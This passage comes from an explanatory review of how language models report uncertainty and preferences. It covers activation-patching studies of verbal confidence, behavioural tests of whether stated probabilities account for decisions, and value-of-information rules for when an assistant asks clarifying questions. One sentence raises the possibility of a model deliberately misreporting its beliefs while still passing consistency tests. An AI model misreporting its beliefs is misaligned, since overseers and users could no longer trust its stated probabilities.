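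The single answer is a stronger baseline than it looks because it is the ideal summary whenever all the samples agree, as they did for half the questions with Qwen 2.5 72B.

| | Summary gives one answer | Summary gives several |
|---|---|---|
| Samples agree | 18% | 36% |
| Samples differ | 7% | 39% |

The summary mentioned several possibilities for two thirds of the questions on which the samples agreed, and for 85% of those on which they differed. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the summaries and the samples as nearly independent. The two matched for 57% of the questions, meaning that the summary mentioned several possibilities when the samples differed or did not when they agreed. By chance, 48% would have matched.

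Even when a summary misdescribes the model's samples, its extra possibilities can make it slightly more informative about the world than a single answer. According to a model judge, the summaries written after reasoning contained the true answer 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the single answer.

The samples may therefore be a poor standard for judging written distributions. A written distribution that is wider than the samples, as in the airport study, does not match them but may be closer to the truth.

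### Tracing a confidence figure through the activations

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied activations to find out whether a model works out its written confidence in an answer only when asked for it, or earlier, while reading the answer. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer and a request to choose one of several classes to describe its confidence in that answer.

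The two important places in the prompt turned out to be the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the model writes its confidence. A model of this type can use only earlier text when it processes a token, so at the line break it does not yet have the request for its confidence.

The main method, activation patching, takes three runs:

1. The model processes the normal prompt, and the experimenters save its activations.
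2. They run the prompt again, but replace the input for the answer's tokens with an average over 100 other prompts. The model can no longer tell what the answer was, and its confidence drops to the lowest class.
3. They repeat the damaged run, but put back the saved activations at a single token and a single layer (one of the successive stages of computation, of which this model has about 60). If the original confidence returns, this place must carry enough information to produce it.

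Restoring the activations at the line break brought back part of the original confidence, with the largest effect at layer 25. Restoring them at the colon brought back nearly all of it, but only after layer 30. Restoring them at the token right after the line break had no effect. The recovery at the colon is expected because the model produces its next word directly from the activations there. The result at the line break is more interesting because the information appears there at an earlier layer and before the request. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model stores a judgment of the answer and retrieves it later.

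The line break might store only the answer, and the model could work out its confidence from that. To check this, they moved activations from the line break of one prompt to that of another. Activations from a low-confidence prompt lowered the confidence in a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between prompts with similar confidence changed the confidence much less.

They also blocked connections between tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9. When they blocked the colon's connection to the line break, the written number changed in about 21% of cases. When they blocked its connection to the question or the answer, the number changed in about 10%, no more than in a control. The 21% effect is modest, and restoring the line break recovered only part of the confidence. The model probably has other routes to the same number, a possibility Kumaran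 and colleagues acknowledge.

The written confidence also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in written confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But the additional information didn't make the written confidence more accurate than the token probabilities, which were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71.

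*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a model declined to answer less often when experimenters strengthened the confidence signals in its activations, and more often when they weakened them. Written confidence also helped predict when a model would decline, even after the experimenters accounted for token probabilities.

An experiment on DeepSeek R1 32B seems to contradict the idea of a stored judgment. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that when the model answered without reasoning, its written confidence was barely better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC 0.56 over 270 questions). With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. On factual questions, the confidence became more informative even though the answers didn't become more accurate. Another model that read only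 the reasoning could produce similar confidence figures. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden confidence to report and has to explore possible answers before it can estimate its confidence.

That claim goes further than their results support. On factual questions, the AUROC without reasoning was 0.66, which is low but above chance. Hu and Levy's argument also suggests that a model may contain information that doesn't appear in its written answers. The model could store a weak signal of its uncertainty and still produce a better estimate after reasoning.

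### Does the number account for the model's decisions?

The behavioural test needs no access to activations. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied it to medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Models read a patient description and wrote the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they read the same description and had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers knew, or could simulate, which patients had the condition.

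If the written probability $p$ contains everything the model uses to judge whether a patient is ill, the model's action $a$ should add no information about the illness $\theta$ once $p$ is known:

$$P(\theta=1\mid p,a)=P(\theta=1\mid p)$$

A model might give each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnose only some of them with it. If half of the diagnosed patients are ill, but only a fifth of the others are, the model's diagnoses must have used evidence that the 30% left out. This holds however the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm, because the harms of those errors are the same for all 100 patients.

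All 16 combinations of four models and four diagnostic tasks failed this condition. To measure how much information the written probability left out, Yamin and colleagues predicted the illness from that probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 5% for both GPT-5 with high reasoning and DeepSeek R1. Across tasks, the reduction ranged from 2% for fever in children to 16% for heart disease.

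A second condition is that as the written probability rises, the model's choices should shift consistently towards actions that make more sense for a sick patient. Nine combinations clearly satisfied this condition, six gave results that were compatible with it but less conclusive, and one (Llama on the fever task) clearly violated it.

The second condition is necessary because a model that wrote random probabilities and acted at random would pass the first. Passing both shows only that a reasonably rational decision-maker with the reported beliefs could have acted the same way. A model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might also pass, so passing doesn't prove that the model holds the beliefs it reports.

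One could run the same test on flights. If the model writes the same percentages for several users on all four features, its recommendations to them shouldn't reveal anything more about their true preferences. In the flight experiment, however, the main problem was that the untrained models' recommendations made poor use of information in their reports, which the first condition alone wouldn't detect.

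In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number could account for many different answers. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, a model answered 16 separate prompts: one for a numerical probability, two for an answer on a five-point scale, and 13 for a yes-or-no decision, including bets at various odds.

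Their statistical model assumes that each case has one hidden degree of belief $z$ between 0 and 1. The chance of a "yes" to decision $j$ depends on it through

$$\ln\frac{P(a_j=1)}{1-P(a_j=1)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for each decision and $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The written probability varies around $z$ itself. After fitting the constants on some cases, Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ for new cases from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%.

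They then estimated $z$ from the written probability alone. To compare this with using all the other answers, they divided the first estimate's accuracy above chance by the second's. With chance at 50%, if the written probability gives 87% and all the other answers give 90%, the ratio is 37/40, or 92.5%. For the best models the ratio was over 90%, so the written probability alone predicted $z$ nearly as well as all the other answers together. For weak models the ratio was considerably lower.

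Weaker models were also affected by how a decision was framed. A bet that pays two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above one third. The same threshold applies when missing the event is twice as bad as a false alarm. Gemma 3 4B used different thresholds for such equivalent decisions, while GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the right threshold in each case.

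However, the model's belief can vary with the reasoning it writes before answering. Smolin and Wilder had two models start reasoning about the same case several times and asked for a probability several times after each start. About half the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning text came before. If this holds for preferences, a model could form different beliefs about a user in two conversations with identical evidence, and each belief could agree with the model's decisions in that conversation.

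### Reconciling the results

SelfReflect suggests that models can't report their uncertainty, while Smolin and Wilder find that the best models report it rather well. SelfReflect compares the reports with the model's sampled answers, and Smolin and Wilder compare them with its decisions. Suppose a model gives a user's price preference a rating of 1 in all 100 samples, writes 70% for that rating, and recommends flights as if price were probably important to the user. The 70% matches the model's recommendations but not its samples, which would put the figure at 100%.

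The tasks also differ. A summary in SelfReflect has to list the alternatives that the model would give, in the right proportions. In the behavioural studies, the alternatives are fixed in advance, and the model only has to give the probability of one event. The price question is closer to the behavioural studies in that it lists all five points, but the model has to give five numbers that are consistent with each other.

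Smolin and Wilder's test is also less sensitive to scale. It fits separate constants for each decision, so written probabilities that are consistently too high can still predict the decisions well. Their best results also come from newer models than any in SelfReflect, and weak models did poorly in both studies. Nobody has run both tests on the same recent model, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to improvements in the models.

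### What a test on preferences would look like

Nearly all of this evidence concerns questions with right answers, such as trivia, diagnoses and the outcomes of experiments. None of the patching or behavioural studies in this section had a model predict what a user likes. Confidence in an answer also differs from a distribution over preferences. Kumaran and colleagues' model could base its confidence on an answer already in the text, but a model writing five percentages for price has no earlier answer to base them on.

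Tsvilodub and colleagues did the closest work, but they didn't compare the beliefs they found in the activations with percentages that the models wrote. Researchers could make this comparison with the same simulated users.

A first step would be to ask an open-weight model for its five percentages and save the activations just before it writes the first one. Probes could then be trained to predict both the ideal percentages and the written ones, and tested on users left out of training. The conversations should all have the same number of rounds but differ in how much the user's choices reveal about their preferences. Otherwise a probe could appear to detect uncertainty when it is only detecting the length of the conversation.

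The second step would be to swap activations between a conversation where the user's choices show that they don't care about the price and one where the choices reveal nothing about it. The mean rating is about 3 in both, but the right distribution is narrow in the first and wide in the second. If moving activations from the second conversation into the first makes the written distribution wider, those activations carry uncertainty as well as the direction of the preference.

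A behavioural check could give the model the option of asking the user about price before it recommends a flight. The recommendation itself can't serve as the check, because the flight with the highest expected score depends only on the means of the distributions. If the written numbers and the decision to ask both change after the same swap, they probably draw on the same information. If only the numbers change, the model is using information to write about uncertainty that it doesn't use to decide whether to ask.

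## What a rating or a distribution lets a system decide

An assistant that has to recommend a flight straight away, as in the flight recommendation experiment, needs only the mean of its belief about each preference. The rest of the distribution matters when the assistant can ask the user a question first. Questions take the user's time, so asking makes sense only if the answer could change the recommendation enough to justify that time.

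### The value of an answer

Decision theorists call the expected gain from learning an answer before choosing the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a compact formula for it. Applied to flights, it reads

$$V(a)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Bigl[\max_o\,\mathbb{E}[r(o)\mid y]\Bigr]-\max_o\,\mathbb{E}[r(o)]$$

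where $a$ is the question, $y$ is the user's answer and $r(o)$ is the score of flight $o$. The first term is the expected score of the flight that the assistant would pick after hearing the answer. The second is the expected score of the flight it would pick now. The assistant should ask if the difference is larger than the cost of asking, measured on the same scale.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 40, 10, 10, 10 and 30% to price ratings of 1 to 5. As before, these ratings stand for weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Two flights differ only in price, which is 0.1 for one and 0.9 for the other on the scale from cheapest to most expensive. The mean weight is −0.1, so the flights score −0.01 and −0.09, and the cheaper one scores slightly higher.

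Now suppose the user reveals their true rating. If it is 1, 2 or 3, the cheap flight is still at least as good. If it is 4, the expensive flight is better by 0.4, and if it is 5, by 0.8. These two ratings have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.30, so the average gain is 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.28, and a question with a penalty of 0.05 is well worth asking.

The rating for this user is 1. A program that has only this rating has to treat it as certain, so no answer from the user could change its recommendation. It calculates that asking has zero value and never asks, although 40% of such users would prefer the expensive flight.

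| Probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 | Mean weight | Recommendation | Value of learning the true rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 10, 10, 10, 30% | −0.1 | Cheap flight | 0.28 |
| 0, 20, 80, 0, 0% | −0.1 | Cheap flight | 0 |
| 40, 30, 30, 0, 0% | −0.55 | Cheap flight | 0 |
| 100, 0, 0, 0, 0% (bare rating of 1) | −1 | Cheap flight | 0 |

The first two beliefs have the same mean, so they favour the cheap flight by the same margin, but only the first gives a reason to ask the user. The third leaves the rating quite uncertain, but none of the likely ratings favours the expensive flight. For a similar reason, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) warns that asking whenever uncertainty passes a fixed threshold isn't guaranteed to be the best policy.

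Asking whether the user would rather pay less or more is worth the same 0.28 as asking for a rating on the five-point scale, because only the direction of the preference affects the choice between these two flights.

If the assistant's belief is right, an answer can't have a negative value before subtracting any penalty for asking, because the assistant can always ignore it. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* for an assistant that updates its belief by Bayes' rule and picks the best of a fixed set of options. They point out that an answer is worth nothing to an assistant that doesn't adapt its choice. The untrained Gemma in the flight experiment barely adapted its choices. A program that computes the recommendation from the updated belief avoids this problem.

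### Asking only when it pays

Dong, Hu and colleagues built an assistant around this calculation in *Value of Information* (January 2026). They adapted their flight task from Qiu and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash is given a user's choices from five sets of flights and has to predict the user's choice from a new set of three. For each of the flights' eight features, the model writes probabilities that the user prefers lower values, prefers higher values or has no preference.

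The model then proposes multiple-choice questions and estimates how likely each answer is. For each answer, it writes a new distribution as if the user had given it. The method calculates each question's value and subtracts a penalty for asking it. If the highest result is positive, the assistant asks that question. Otherwise it recommends a flight.

The table gives the results for GPT-4.1. The last two columns subtract 0.01 or 0.05 from the reward for every question.

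| Method | Questions per user | Reward | Net reward at 0.01 | Net reward at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Let the model decide when to ask | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Always ask four questions | 4 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ask until 90% confident | 2.82 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Value of information, cost set to 0.01 | 1.49 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
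| Value of information, cost set to 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The method asked about one and a half questions per user and earned the same reward as always asking four. The confidence rule asked almost twice as many questions as the method and earned less, so choosing which question to ask probably mattered as well as deciding whether to ask. Dong and colleagues didn't test an assistant that had only ratings, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the written distributions.

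Another example shows why confidence alone is a poor guide to when to stop asking questions. The assistant guesses an animal for a reward of 1 or diagnoses a patient for a reward of 10, and each question reduces the reward by 0.05. At 90% confidence, perfect information could add at most 0.1 to the expected reward for the animal, but up to 1 for the diagnosis. In the medical case, a rule that stopped at 90% would have settled on a wrong diagnosis after nine questions. The value-of-information method still estimated the next question's value at 0.70 and continued. In the animal game, it stopped after eight questions with the right answer at 55% confidence, while the confidence rule continued to seventeen questions.

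The assistant's designer has to choose the penalty for asking a question, partly by guesswork. Dong and colleagues use a fixed penalty per question and acknowledge that real mental effort is harder to model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users set limits on how many words they are willing to read and write. A message within the limit has no penalty, and beyond it the penalty rises to 1 at twice the limit.

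### When the user can correct a mistake

The assistant in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' September 2026 study builds its distribution from ratings. When a request is ambiguous, the model proposes five things the user might mean and rates each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It then divides each rating by the total, so ratings of 10, 5, 5, 0 and 0 become 50, 25, 25, 0 and 0%. A system could do the same with the price question by having the model rate how well each of the five preferences fits the user's choices. But a preference rated 5 isn't necessarily half as likely as one rated 10, so the percentages would need a calibration check.

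The assistant had to answer ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film versions. Another language model played the user, and a judge model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. With Llama 3.1 8B and the tightest word limits, the assistant asked the user 1.9 questions on average and scored 0.537, compared with 0.495 when it answered immediately. A variant that chose questions only to reduce uncertainty asked up to 9.1 questions but never scored above 0.540. The original assistant's best score was 0.553, with 5.6 questions.

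In a second version of the test, the user could correct an unsatisfactory answer. The assistant then asked fewer questions, 1.0 on average, received 1.25 corrections and scored 0.564. Under a rule of asking until the distribution was narrow enough, the number of questions instead rose from 3.9 to 9.9, and the score was 0.541.

Likewise, if the assistant only suggests a flight, the user can turn it down, which does little harm and reveals something about their preferences. If it buys the ticket, a mistake is expensive. The belief of 40, 10, 10, 10 and 30% could therefore justify asking the user before buying a ticket but not before suggesting a flight.

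In a second task, closer to user preferences, the assistant planned cooking tasks for simulated people with hidden wishes, such as wanting non-dairy milk. When its prompt included other users' preferences as examples, it satisfied 56% of new users' wishes. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

Neither of these studies tested the assistant with real users. Pranav M R and colleagues did, with 76 people who tried to reproduce a reference image by describing it to an assistant. Training the assistant to ask better questions brought the images closer to the reference, with fewer questions and in less time. This assistant doesn't write a distribution. Its training rewarded it for recovering details that the experimenters had removed from the request, so an assistant can learn to ask useful questions without writing explicit percentages.

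### When the percentages are wrong

Overconfident percentages make an assistant ask too few questions. Suppose a user's choices justify the belief in the worked example, but the model writes 80, 10, 5, 5 and 0%. The calculated value of asking drops from 0.28 to 0.02. If the assistant subtracts 0.05 for the burden of each question, it doesn't ask, and it gives up an average net gain of 0.23.

The damage depends on which probabilities are too small. If a softmax temperature of 0.5 sharpens the original belief, it becomes roughly 57, 4, 4, 4 and 32%, and asking is still worth 0.27 because a 5 still has a probability of about 32%.

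Percentages that are too flat lead to too many questions. If the user's choices justify 80, 10, 5, 5 and 0% but the model writes 20% for every point, asking seems to be worth 0.24 when it is worth 0.02, so the assistant asks and loses 0.03 on average. Missing a useful question can lose much more than asking a needless one, which loses at most the penalty for asking. But if the distribution stays flat after each answer, the assistant keeps asking and the losses add up.

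Dong and colleagues' results show signs of both errors. In GPT-4.1's flight results, when questions cost 0.05, the version with the cost set to 0.01 did better than the version with the correct cost, which must therefore have undervalued some questions. Gemini overvalued some questions in a test that combined animal guessing and diagnosis. When each question cost 0.20, its total score was −0.96, although it could have scored 0 by never asking. With accurate estimates, a rule that asks only when the gain exceeds the cost shouldn't do worse on average than never asking. The study doesn't establish whether the written beliefs or the simulated answers caused these errors.

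A fixed threshold has a similar problem, because models use the numbers differently. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had models write a number for how incomplete a request was, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing), and ask for clarification when that number exceeded a threshold. In a simulated household, half of the tasks lacked an object or a location.

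| Threshold | GPT-5.1: incomplete tasks caught | GPT-5.1: requests that were justified | DeepSeek V3.2: incomplete tasks caught | DeepSeek V3.2: requests that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62% | 90% | 98% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 48% | 94% | 93% | 59% |
| 0.75 | 4% | 99% | 98% | 80% |

The highest threshold worked best for DeepSeek, but at that threshold GPT-5.1 missed nearly every incomplete task. A developer who switches models therefore has to set the threshold again.

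An inaccurate distribution can also lead a system to choose the wrong questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) found that models put far too much probability on a few possibilities and often proposed ones that earlier answers had ruled out. Its method prompts the model for a varied list, removes possibilities that contradict earlier answers and gives the rest equal probability. GPT-4o identified the animal in 93% of twenty-questions games with this method and 25% with its uncorrected distribution. Some of that gap may come from worse final guesses rather than worse questions, since the guesses depend on the same distribution.

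The flight experiment wouldn't reveal errors in a distribution's spread, because its recommendations depended only on the means. A system using a token readout with accurate means and too little spread would still recommend good flights, but it would ask the user questions too rarely.

### Leaving the decision to the model

A system could skip the calculation and let the model decide when to ask. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) let seven open-weight models either answer a question themselves or lose points to consult an expert. Under the largest penalty, a correct expert answer earned fewer points than a wrong answer of the model's own, but the models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of cases.

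In a separate trivia test with eight models, an external rule that compared expected scores earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own decisions. The rule did as well or slightly better when it used each model's average accuracy instead of its confidence in the particular question, so the improvement came from doing the arithmetic outside the model, and the confidence figures for individual questions added nothing. If this carries over to preferences, a distribution for each user is worth collecting only if it separates users better than the model's average success rate does.

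Smaller models also make mistakes when they apply their own probabilities. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked models whether to intervene in cases such as supporting a student who might drop out. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, support is the right choice if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. With the costs reversed, the threshold is 91%, so a 30% risk justifies support in the first case but not in the second. Models with up to 12 billion parameters often made decisions that contradicted the probability they had just written, and they changed the probability when the prompt mentioned costs. It is therefore safer to ask for the percentages before mentioning costs and to let a program make the decision.

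### When a rating is enough

Ratings are often enough to rank many items. To put 500 articles in order for one reader, a model can write 500 digits instead of 2,500 percentages. If too many articles tie, the mean of a token readout can separate them with no extra writing. In Choudhury and colleagues' film task, a model scored each of ten recommendations from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, and the experimenters needed only the average to compare methods. In the purchase-intent surveys described earlier, ratings also ranked products fairly well, even though they were badly compressed towards 3.

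This works because stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the order. It fails when a program has to weigh one rating against another, as in the earlier example with flights A and B.

A rating is also enough when asking the user would cost at least as much as any answer could be worth. If the two flights in the worked example had prices of 0.45 and 0.55, learning the user's rating would be worth at most 0.05, even if the belief were split evenly between 1 and 5. An assistant would then have no reason to ask a question that cost 0.05 or more, whatever the distribution.
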